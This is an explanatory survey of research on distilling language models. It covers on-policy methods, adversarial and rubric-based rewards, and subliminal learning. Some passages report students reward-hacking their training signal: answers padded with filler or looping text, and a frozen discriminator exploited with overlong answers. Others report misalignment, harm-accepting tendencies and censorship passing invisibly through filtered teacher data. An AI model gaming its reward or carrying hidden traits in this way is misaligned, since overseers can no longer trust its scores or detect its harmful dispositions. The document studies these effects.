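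Adding the student's answers after the teacher's also restored the science score, but it undid much of what the student had learned from Claude. The quick recovery in the chat experiments may have involved the same loss.

Mixing the student's own solutions with the teacher's worked poorly for Huang and colleagues. When the student had written half the solutions, its LiveCodeBench score fell from 55.1% to 45.5%. They tested the student on the same subject as the teacher's text, while de la Fuente and Conmy tested it on science questions unrelated to Claude's answers. Including the student's own answers may protect its general skills but still leave it worse on prompts like the teacher's. De la Fuente and Conmy did not test for this.

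Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate, which makes each change to the weights smaller, greatly reduced how much general ability models lost when fine-tuned on a specialised subject.

### Training on answers without reasoning

Some Qwen models can answer with or without a separate reasoning step. The chat experiments included two of these models, trained on another model's answers with reasoning switched off and then tested on mathematics with it switched on. These students kept more of their mathematical ability than students trained in the usual way. This supports the style explanation, because the training had never pushed the models to reason as the teacher did.

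Training on answers without their reasoning can deprive the student of much of what it needs to learn. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) compared training on a DeepSeek model's final responses with training on reasoning that another model had reconstructed from them. The reconstructed reasoning was more useful, and 1,250 examples of it were enough to improve the student on all four benchmarks.

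This remedy also does not always protect the skill being taught. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training on the student's reasoning combined with the teacher's final answers gave the lowest LiveCodeBench score of any method, 35.3%. The teacher's programs might not have followed from the student's reasoning.

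## Students that write their own answers during training

On-policy distillation trains a student model on answers it wrote itself. This goes further than rewriting a teacher's text in the student's style, which only brings the text closer to what the student would write. The student answers a prompt, the teacher scores or corrects the answer, and the student is updated before it answers the next prompt. According to *Mismatch Matters*, the developers of Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 used this method.

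### Errors that compound

In ordinary distillation, a student learns to predict each token from the teacher's text up to that point. When the student later answers a question, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Suppose a student working out 17 × 24 writes "17 × 20 = 350". If the teacher never makes this mistake, none of its solutions show how to recover from it. The student may then add 68 and answer 418.

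Researchers had already met this problem when training machines to imitate experts. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* traces the idea of on-policy training to DAgger, a method published by Ross and colleagues in 2011. If an imitator has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step and, in the worst case, then gets every later step wrong too, it will make about 5 wrong steps on average in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200. Doubling the task's length therefore roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps. An imitator that always recovered at the next step would average only 0.1 wrong steps in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

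DAgger trains the learner on what the expert would do in the situations the learner gets into. This reduces the compounding of errors only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and the learner can learn to do the same.

### Scoring with the teacher's probabilities

Agarwal and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). Their method lets the trainer choose what fraction λ of the training answers the student writes, and how to measure its disagreement with the teacher. With q for the teacher, p for the student and one common measure, the loss for a prompt x is

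$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{fixed}}[d(y)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[d(y)],\qquad d(y)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

Here y is an answer and y_{<t} is the part before token t. With λ = 0, all the answers come from a fixed dataset, and with λ = 1 the student writes all of them.

The KL divergence here puts the student first, the reverse of the usual distillation loss. The usual order penalises a student most for assigning too little probability to words that are likely under the teacher, while the reverse order penalises it for assigning too much to words that are unlikely under the teacher. If a teacher has two ways of answering and a small student can't reproduce both, the usual order tends to spread the student's probability over both ways and the useless answers in between, while the reverse order tends to concentrate it on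 one way.

Many trainers save computation by scoring only the token that the student wrote:

$$a_t=\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the student gives "350" a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is −3.7 and training makes "350" less likely. Suppose the student then writes "Wait", which it gives a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gives 0.60. The score is +1.8, so training makes this recovery more likely.

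A student that rarely writes "Wait" gets little of this help, because the score covers only what the student writes. *Mismatch Matters* reports an experiment in which the tokens that the teacher favoured but the student rarely produced had a median probability of 0.0002 under the student. Correcting only this gap raised the student's accuracy in mathematics from 6.9% to 18.3%.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

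A trainer with black-box access can't calculate these scores. In November 2025, Ye, Dong and colleagues proposed Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. GAD trains a second model, the discriminator, to produce a score from the teacher's text. As in the GANs used to generate images, the discriminator is paired with a generator. In GAD, the student is the generator and the teacher's answers take the place of real images.

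Ye and colleagues first collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. They fine-tuned the student on these answers for one pass through the data. Meanwhile they trained the discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a single score D for a prompt and its answer. For the teacher's answer y_T and the student's answer y_S, the discriminator's loss is

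$$-\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_T)-D(x,y_S)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The loss is 0.69 when the teacher's and student's answers score the same, 0.13 when the teacher's answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Training therefore pushes the scores of the teacher's answers above those of the student's.

For the next two passes, the student writes eight answers to each prompt and the discriminator scores them. Reinforcement learning makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The discriminator then trains on the new answers, so it keeps learning to detect the remaining differences.

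These repeated updates were essential. When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student began exploiting a weakness in it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens while the teacher's averaged 329. When both models kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. Skipping the discriminator's first pass lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below plain imitation. A larger discriminator did not help, perhaps because the two models need to be evenly matched.

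### What the judge's scores can establish

GAD's best-known result is for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student that plain imitation had barely improved. With GAD, the student scored 52.1, compared with 51.7 for its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. On the Dolly instructions, where imitation had lowered the student's score, GAD raised it from 49.1 to 50.4. Ye and colleagues describe the student as comparable to its teacher.

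The judge, GPT-4o, graded its own answer and the student's out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The reported score is the student's grade as a percentage of the two grades added together, so 50 means a tie with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's answers got 8 out of 10, a score of 52.1 corresponds to a grade of about 8.7, and the teacher's 51.7 to about 8.6.

Before training, the original 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 on the 80 questions once used to evaluate Vicuna, and GPT-5-Chat scored 49.9. Because the judge already rated the two models almost equally, its scores can't show that GAD closed the gap in ability between them. Longer answers may also have raised the trained student's score, since GAD increased its average answer from 322 to 439 tokens and the judge's instructions rewarded detail. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which saved version of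 each student to report.

The scores are better evidence that GAD beats plain imitation at chat. GAD scored higher for all five students on all four test sets. People also compared answers for three of the students, and in almost all of these comparisons they preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the other answer less than 30% of the time. They did not compare any student with GPT-5-Chat.

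Contest mathematics can be graded without relying on a judge's taste. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GAD to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. The student's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 24.2% to 27.5%. They were testing GAD as a rival to their own method and may not have found GAD's best settings, but another text-only method raised the same student's accuracy above 60%.

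### SODA

GAD is expensive because it trains two models and generates new answers at every step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, replaced the discriminator with answers that the student writes once, before any training. SODA pairs each of these with the teacher's answer to the same prompt and assumes that the teacher's is better. After a short period of plain imitation, it trains the student with the loss

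$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_T\mid x)}{p_0(y_T\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y_S\mid x)}{p_0(y_S\mid x)}\right),$$

where p₀ is a copy of the student saved after the imitation stage and β controls how closely the student stays to that copy. The loss falls when the teacher's answer becomes more likely than it was for the copy, or when the student's old answer becomes less likely. Plain imitation does only the first of these.

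| Student | Before | Plain imitation | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

These are GPT-4o's scores on prompts like those in training. Across four students and four test sets, SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 cases, by 0.9 points on average. Chen and colleagues took GAD's scores from the GAD paper instead of rerunning the method, so such small differences are uncertain. SODA's savings are much clearer, since training the 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27% less memory.

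The rejected answers have to come from the student itself, because a student gains little from learning to avoid mistakes it was never likely to make. When Chen and colleagues used a Llama model's answers as the rejected ones for the smallest Qwen student, its score fell from 49.2 to 48.0. Deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini gave a score of 47.7.

Replacing the student's old answers with newer ones partway through training lowered the score to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when the replacement happened. Chen and colleagues argue that the improved student's answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so penalising them taught it less. GAD is less prone to this problem because it compares the student's answers with each other. Chen and colleagues also expect SODA to work less well for students of around 72 billion parameters or more, whose first answers may already be about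 as good as the teacher's.

### Feedback from a list of criteria

Hong and colleagues have the teacher write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers, because a single score doesn't show what is wrong with an answer. For each prompt, the teacher writes four answers and the student writes eight. The teacher then reads all twelve and writes 4 to 12 weighted criteria that good answers should meet, focusing on what the student's answers lack. It marks each student answer, with its source hidden, as passing or failing each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer passes.

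One problem was to find a number n that makes n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 a multiple of 2024. No such number exists, because n³ + 3n² + 2n equals n(n+1)(n+2), which is always even, and adding 1 makes it odd. One student answer had the correct factorisation but lacked the argument about odd and even numbers. It met criteria worth 17 of 22 points, for a reward of 0.77. Another had an invented derivation and a guessed result of 337. It earned 5 points for giving a final answer, for a reward of 0.23. When the teacher instead gave each answer a single overall score, the two got 0.70 and 0.55.

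With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, the method raised the 4-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 from 24.2% to 65.0%. Most of this gain did not depend on the criteria, since a single overall score from GPT-5.2 gave 62.5%. The student answered with its reasoning mode switched off, so some of the gain may come from reasoning it could already do. On three tests of science, medicine and following instructions, it gained less than two points.

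Criteria written without seeing any answers gave 60.8%, but criteria based on only one teacher answer gave 47.1%. Hong and colleagues suggest that such criteria can copy that answer's method and penalise other valid ones.

They also compared text and probabilities directly, using a teacher with public weights, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Training | What the trainer uses | AIME 2024 | Average of four contests |
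|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 24.2 | 15.6 |
| Plain imitation | Teacher's text | 26.7 | 17.3 |
| On-policy distillation | Teacher's probabilities | 47.9 | 32.8 |
| On-policy distillation with criteria | Teacher's text | 63.3 | 45.9 |
| The teacher itself | | 76.3 | 56.5 |

The method with criteria performed better, although text normally carries less information than probabilities. It matched the best AIME score of the method using probabilities in 5.5 hours instead of 34.4. Token probabilities measure how closely an answer follows the teacher's way of writing, while the criteria record the teacher's judgement of the finished work. The criteria scored a correct student solution above a wrong one 90% of the time. The teacher's probabilities did so 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

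### Repetition and answer length

Teacher hacking on fixed data came from memorising a limited set of answers. On-policy training removes that cause but adds another, because the student writes the text on which the trainer measures its disagreement with the teacher.

*Mismatch Matters* describes a student whose answers became more repetitive during training. At the start, 16.8% of its answers to mathematics problems got stuck in a loop, and by the end 48.4% did. One answer contained "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Language models tend to continue repetitive text, and when the teacher was given looping text from the student, it continued the loop in 93% of cases.

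The researchers then varied the number of repetitions in the text. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL divergence between the student and the teacher 63-fold, so a worthless answer looked like near-perfect agreement and got almost no correction. Selecting the tokens on which the two models agree, as some methods do, can't solve this. Training only on the 60% of positions with the closest agreement gave the student an accuracy of 7.2%, compared with 14.6% when it trained only on the 20% with the greatest disagreement.

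A student can also raise its score by writing a longer answer, even without repetition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* that many trainers average the token scores over an answer. Suppose 200 tokens of bad reasoning average −0.5. If the student adds 800 tokens of filler that score zero, the average rises to −0.1. Some students instead learned to write a safe opening such as "We are given the problem" and then stop. In both cases the average score rose while accuracy fell. Wang and colleagues report that limiting the size of each token's score prevented both behaviors.

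### Collapse with some teachers and students

The same training method can work for one pair of models and fail for another. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared two teacher-student pairs on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. In the first pair, the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had made by training that same model further. The student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, without severe repetition.

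In the second pair, Qwen3-4B was the teacher and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model was the student. The student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of its answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Of the teacher's own answers, 2.1% hit the limit and none were severely repetitive. The problem was not visible in the training loss, which fell smoothly for both pairs.

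Cui and colleagues found a warning sign in the untrained students' answers, which they ranked by the teacher's average token score. JustRL's highest-scoring answers were shorter and more often correct than the rest. Qwen3-4B's highest-scoring answers were longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct, so a teacher that writes well can evidently still give high scores to bad answers. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them common.

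Cui and colleagues tried two remedies with the failing pair. The first excluded every answer that reached the length limit. This left only about a tenth of the answers for training, but average accuracy over four contests still rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. The second started from a student that had already gone through ordinary fine-tuning. This student reached 16.4% and never collapsed, partly because it was better to begin with and partly because it rarely wrote the answers that the teacher wrongly favoured.

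### What makes feedback informative

A teacher model can answer correctly and still give its student poor feedback. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *More Informed Teachers, Less Reliable Supervision*, studied questions that require combining facts from several documents. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. One teacher scored 93.1%, but only because they had shown it the correct answer and the supporting evidence, and its student scored 40.9%. They gave another teacher only highlighted evidence. It scored 51.4%, and its student scored 50.3%.

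The trouble comes from scoring every token of a long answer when only a few matter. Suppose the correct answer is "Paris" and the student writes "According to the second document, the answer is Paris". A teacher that expects one word gives "According" a low probability, so the student is penalized for a correct answer. Huang and colleagues examined 472 correct student answers that a well-informed teacher had preferred to an alternative. The net score was negative for the whole text in 78% of them, and for the words that state the answer in 58%. When a trainer already has the correct answers, plain fine-tuning on them may work better than on-policy distillation. In one comparison, fine-tuning reached 74.8%, while on-policy distillation reached at most 60.9%.

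Wang and colleagues propose a simple test of a teacher's feedback. Let ā be the average of the token scores a_t over one student answer. The teacher's informativeness is

$$I=\mathbb{E}[\bar a\mid\text{correct}]-\mathbb{E}[\bar a\mid\text{wrong}].$$

If correct answers average −0.2 and wrong ones −0.5, informativeness is the difference, 0.3, and training favours the correct answers. A negative value means training favours the wrong ones. A trainer can calculate informativeness before training, but needs the teacher's probabilities and a way to check the student's answers.

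Wang and colleagues used it to compare four teachers for the same 1.7-billion-parameter base model. The strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model that had gone through reinforcement learning, had negative informativeness throughout, and its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. The best student came from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained by the same method, whose informativeness started negative and became positive. Strong teachers can also be poor sources of fixed reasoning traces, but difficulty following the teacher's text can't explain the result here, because the student never sees any text from the teacher.

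An average over whole answers doesn't show which pieces of feedback help. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, tested individual tokens. At a point where a student could continue in several ways, they had it finish the answer many times from each continuation and counted how often it succeeded. To improve the student's chances most, training should change the logit of token j in proportion to

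$$p_j\,(S_j-\bar S),$$

where p_j is the student's probability for the token, S_j is its success rate after writing it, and S̄ is the average success rate at that point. If two continuations each have a probability of 0.5 and lead to success 90% and 30% of the time, the values are +0.15 and −0.15. Armandpour and colleagues compared this ideal change with the one that distillation would make, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to +1 for the same direction.

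The two were almost unrelated. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student answering yes-or-no questions about a text, the average was 0.058 on answers that ended up wrong and 0.001 on answers that ended up right. Many disagreements between teacher and student were over style, such as whether to write "four" or "4". When the student was already succeeding, the teacher had little else to correct. The same pattern appeared with a smaller student and with MMLU questions, though one of the differences on MMLU could have been due to chance. These results suggest trainers might do better to use the teacher mainly on the student's failures.

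Armandpour and colleagues also had students act as their own teachers, with a correct solution added to the prompt. Summarising the solution nearly doubled agreement with the ideal change for the 1.7-billion-parameter student. It slightly reduced agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter student, which seemed to need every step written out.

### New skills and missing facts

Feedback on the student's own answers can't easily teach it something it would never write. Cui and colleagues compared students before and after successful on-policy distillation by giving them 256 attempts at each AIME problem. The trained students did much better with one attempt, but their advantage disappeared as the number of attempts grew. For the few problems that only a trained student had solved, the researchers gave the original student 768 more attempts and checked the solutions by hand. No problem remained that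 only the trained student could solve. Wang and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed as the number of attempts rose to 1,024. Training on a stronger model's reasoning traces, by contrast, gives the student text it might never have produced.

A weak teacher can also make a better student worse. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) used JustRL-1.5B as the student and the model it was made from as the teacher. The student's AIME performance fell towards the teacher's, even though the teacher scored only the opening of each answer.

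*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested skills and facts separately, with one artificial task for each. When the teacher had a skill that the student lacked, the student's share of exactly correct answers rose from near zero to over 95% in all four models. When the answers depended on facts the student had not learned, the share never rose above about 30%. The teacher gave high probability to the correct digits, but the student kept spreading its probability over candidates it could not distinguish.

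## Number lists that carry a teacher's preferences

In most of the cases so far, a reader could find what the student had copied in the teacher's text, such as a style or a repeated mistake. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student only on a teacher's lists of numbers. The student acquired the teacher's preference for owls, meaning a tendency to name the owl when asked for a favourite animal, even though readers could not find that preference in the lists. The researchers called this subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from outputs whose content has nothing to do with that trait.

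### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues prompted one copy of GPT-4.1, the teacher, to favour owls and had it continue lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which the list 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 continues with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. A filter discarded every answer that was not in a strict number format. Cloud's team then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal in many wordings.

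According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite. The control is necessary because fine-tuning on thousands of number lists can itself change a model's answers.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote program code or reasoning traces for mathematics problems. In another version, the teacher had been fine-tuned on insecure code and had become misaligned, meaning that it tended to give harmful answers. A student trained on its number lists also became misaligned, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on its reasoning traces did too, although the researchers had kept only traces that reached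 correct answers and showed no sign of misalignment. Students of aligned teachers did not become misaligned.

Cloud and colleagues read many examples and asked language models to classify them, but neither method reliably found the traits in the data. Putting examples in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, did not reveal the traits either.

Favourite animals are very simple traits, but later experiments also passed on skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher was fine-tuned to count letters in words and then answered the everyday Alpaca instructions. A student trained on those answers became better at counting letters. A control student, trained on answers from a teacher without the letter-counting fine-tuning, stayed at the original model's 26.6% accuracy.

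### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain how unrelated outputs can carry a trait. Suppose that the teacher and student start with identical weights, and that learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. For any input x, let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs on x then differ from the original model's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

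$$\Delta_S\approx\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S\approx\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0,$$

where η is the learning rate. The product Δ_T · Δ_S is positive when the two changes point at least partly in the same direction and negative when they point in opposing directions. It can't be negative here, because the right-hand side is a square. It is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on its outputs for x. The input x doesn't need any connection with the trait.

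For example, take a model with two weights, and suppose learning the trait raises the teacher's weights by 0.2 and 0.1. On some unrelated input, the model's output is the first weight minus the second, so the teacher's output is now 0.1 higher than the student's. Training the student to match it raises the student's first weight by 0.01 and lowers its second by 0.01. The second weight has moved away from the teacher's, but the dot product of the teacher's and student's changes is positive (0.2 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001), so overall the student has moved towards the teacher.

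If the teacher learned the trait by taking one step to reduce some loss, the student's step cannot increase that loss, as long as both steps are small enough for these approximations to hold. The student therefore tends to learn the trait along with the unrelated outputs.

The theorem assumes a shared starting point and a single small step, and it doesn't determine how far the student will move. In the owl experiment, however, the student took many steps and saw sampled numbers instead of the teacher's full outputs. The teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt, so strictly there was no Δ_T. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation that fits a prompted teacher better. A prompt shifts a model's internal activations in some direction, and the student learns weights that produce a similar shift. When adding an animal's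 direction to the original model's activations did not make it favour that animal, as with raccoons and giraffes, training on number lists did not transfer the preference either.

### Recognising digits without seeing any

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier, with a student trained on neither digits nor class outputs. Hinton and colleagues' earlier student learned to recognise 3s without being trained on any, but its training did include other digits and the teacher's probabilities for every class.

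In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) used a network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on 50,000 handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The extra outputs changed anyway, because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student started with the same weights as the untrained teacher and was trained to match only the three extra outputs, on 60,000 images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student classified real digits with 55.3% accuracy on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across runs.

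The theorem covers only the first training step, so Kitkana and Arora measured the effect of later steps. In 78% of steps, the direction that brought the student closer to the teacher's extra outputs also improved its digit recognition. The two directions were nearly unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means identical, but the small effect accumulated over training. When the researchers removed the shared part from each step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its digit accuracy fell to 10.1%. Trainers could rarely use this as a remedy, because finding the shared part required labelled digits, and in practice they would need to know which trait to look for.

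The theorem's guarantee does not hold if the student and teacher start with different weights. The student must then also make up for the difference between two unrelated networks, and each of its weights may affect its outputs differently from the teacher's corresponding weight. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) concluded from digit experiments in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that a shared start is a strict requirement. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found instead, in *Learning Through Noise*, that a closely matched start is unnecessary if the two networks have compatible output layers. That is plausible for this design because the class outputs and the extra outputs are computed from the same hidden features. If the output layers match, a student that reproduces the extra outputs may have to develop features like the teacher's, whatever its starting weights.

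### Training settings and the amount of data

Whether a language model picks up a hidden preference depends heavily on how the trainer fine-tunes it. Feng and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats. The student named cats as its favourite 3% of the time when they trained all its weights, but 87% of the time when they used LoRA with as few added weights as possible. Penalties that kept the weight changes small also strengthened the transfer.

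This is surprising because limiting changes to a model usually protects its other behaviour. Feng and colleagues suggest that adopting the preference is a simple change that slightly improves the student's predictions on all the lists. A student with more freedom to change can memorise individual lists instead. Some measures that protect a student's general skills during fine-tuning, such as penalising large changes, may therefore make it more likely to pick up a hidden trait.

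More data had a similar effect. With 500,000 lists, even the student whose weights were all trained came to strongly prefer cats. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times was much less effective, which fits the explanation, since a student can memorise repeated lists but not a constant supply of new ones. Fresh answers therefore strengthened the unwanted transfer here, although they prevented teacher hacking.

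Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* that more data also makes the transferred preference more specific. After training on a small number of lists from a teacher that favoured tigers, a student might favour lions. For each of 16 animals, they trained a student on lists from a teacher that favoured that animal, and checked whether the student's preference for it had risen more than for any other animal, relative to a control student. It had for 2 of the 16 animals with 1,000 examples and for 14 with 40,000.

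In another experiment, students were trained on number lists from a teacher prompted to behave maliciously. Language models judged 2.0% of a control student's answers to open questions unsafe, compared with 10.7% for a student trained on 10,000 of the malicious teacher's examples, 23.0% with 20,000 and 33.7% with 40,000. Human judges gave similar figures. When asked how to make money quickly, the control student suggested selling unused items online, while the others suggested scams. Yet the students were about as likely as before to open with a refusal when a request was plainly harmful. A developer who tested only a student trained on a small pilot dataset, or who checked only for refusals, could miss most of the change.

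### Number lists from an unrelated model

Cloud and colleagues found that number lists from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, therefore limits the claim to teachers and students with the same or "behaviourally matched" base models. The theorem gives reason to expect this limit. The explanation based on activations also supports it, because the direction for a trait in one model helped predict that model's own trait-influenced text more reliably than another model's.

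The limit is not absolute. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small base models that differ in known ways, such as in their starting weights or the order of their training text. They fine-tuned thousands of students on number lists and counted how many gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

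| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

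All these counts are well above chance, so none of the shared properties is strictly necessary. But transfer between different models was far weaker, and in Pythia the largest effects often came after the students had been trained for so long that they became worse at predicting ordinary text. A shared base model is therefore by far the most important condition for transfer through numbers, but using a different one does not guarantee safety.

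In these small models, part of the signal was how often the biased teacher started a list with each number. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies and made artificial lists by drawing every number at random according to them, so that no number depended on the ones before it. The artificial lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled GPT-4.1 nano's numbers across its lists, the transfer mostly disappeared, which suggests that the order and context of the numbers matter more in larger models.

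### Traits that pass through ordinary text

Ordinary sentences can carry preferences from one model family to another more easily than numbers can. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, researchers had a Gemma model answer open-ended questions with a hidden fondness for a subject such as Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Joseph Stalin. They removed answers that mentioned the subject explicitly or implicitly. Qwen and OLMo students trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the subject.

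This looks like the owl experiment but may have a different cause. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found faint traces of the subject in such data that people and language models could often spot by reading it. For instance, an answer might mention rain or fish and chips without naming London. Models from different companies learn these associations from human writing, so such traces can affect any of them. By contrast, a pattern in number lists that depends on one model's weights should mostly affect close copies of that model.

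Transfer to an unrelated model therefore suggests that the text carries some shared meaning, though Tang and colleagues' results show that it isn't proof. Dong and colleagues report results that are also hard to classify. They told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, Claude or another model, and trained a Gemma student on its off-topic outputs with all the models' names removed. With 100,000 examples, the student ranked the teacher's assigned identity above the alternatives for all five identities tested. They compared each student with one trained on an ordinary Qwen model's outputs, so the result reflects the assigned identity and not just training on Qwen's text. They did not establish what in the outputs conveyed the identity.

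### Correct answers from a harm-accepting teacher

The October 2026 study *Imprinting* tested whether useful training data can carry an unwanted tendency from one base model to another. The researchers made two versions of Qwen3-32B by training it on 22 short scenarios. One version became more willing to risk harm to people to reach a practical goal, and the other less willing. Both remained about as good at science and mathematics as the original.

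The teachers then answered 16,364 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The researchers kept only questions that every teacher had answered correctly, so each student trained on correct answers to the same questions. The researchers then tested the students on workplace decisions in which reaching a goal might hurt someone. The table shows how often two of the students chose the safer action.

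| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

IBM's Granite shares no base model with the teacher, and the gap is large. But the effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, which hardly changed Granite at all. Tests of whether students would comply with harmful requests showed no consistent difference between the teachers.

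To find what carried the tendency, the researchers marked the positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. These made up about 2% of the text and often involved ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Excluding them from the loss reduced the gap between Granite's two students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Excluding the same number of other words made little difference to the gaps, and neither exclusion significantly affected the students' accuracy on new questions.

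The remaining gap shows that the signal was not confined to those words. It also survived paraphrasing, which should have mostly destroyed a pattern that depended on exact wording. The teachers may have differed slightly in reasoning or emphasis, which a paraphrase would preserve. If so, the signal would be weak but meaningful, closer to the one in the Catholicism experiment than to the one in the number lists.

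### A company's test of political censorship

In July 2026 the company CTGT published evidence that an unwanted trait can fail to transfer, in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026). CTGT markets finance models, including the student in this test, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then asked about subjects that are politically sensitive in China and about similar events elsewhere. One pair of questions covered the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine.

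Four American models scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. On 76 pairs of political questions, the answers from the teacher, DeepSeek, scored 45.45 points higher on the Chinese subject than on its counterpart. The student's gap was 0.43 points before training and −1.39 afterwards, so it had learned no measurable censorship. Its financial reasoning improved, but a copy of the student trained on its own corrected answers reached the same level. The student may therefore have needed little from DeepSeek, which weakens the test as evidence that distillation can transfer skill without censorship.

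Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, got the opposite result with a different Chinese teacher. A Qwen model answered 20,000 general prompts, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model was trained on the answers. Conmy removed the only four examples that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. The student still denied about 35% of the documented facts in a set of questions about such subjects, compared with 44% for the teacher and 1% for the Llama model before this training. Comparing the student with a base model can make the effect look larger, though, because base models don't reliably answer questions.

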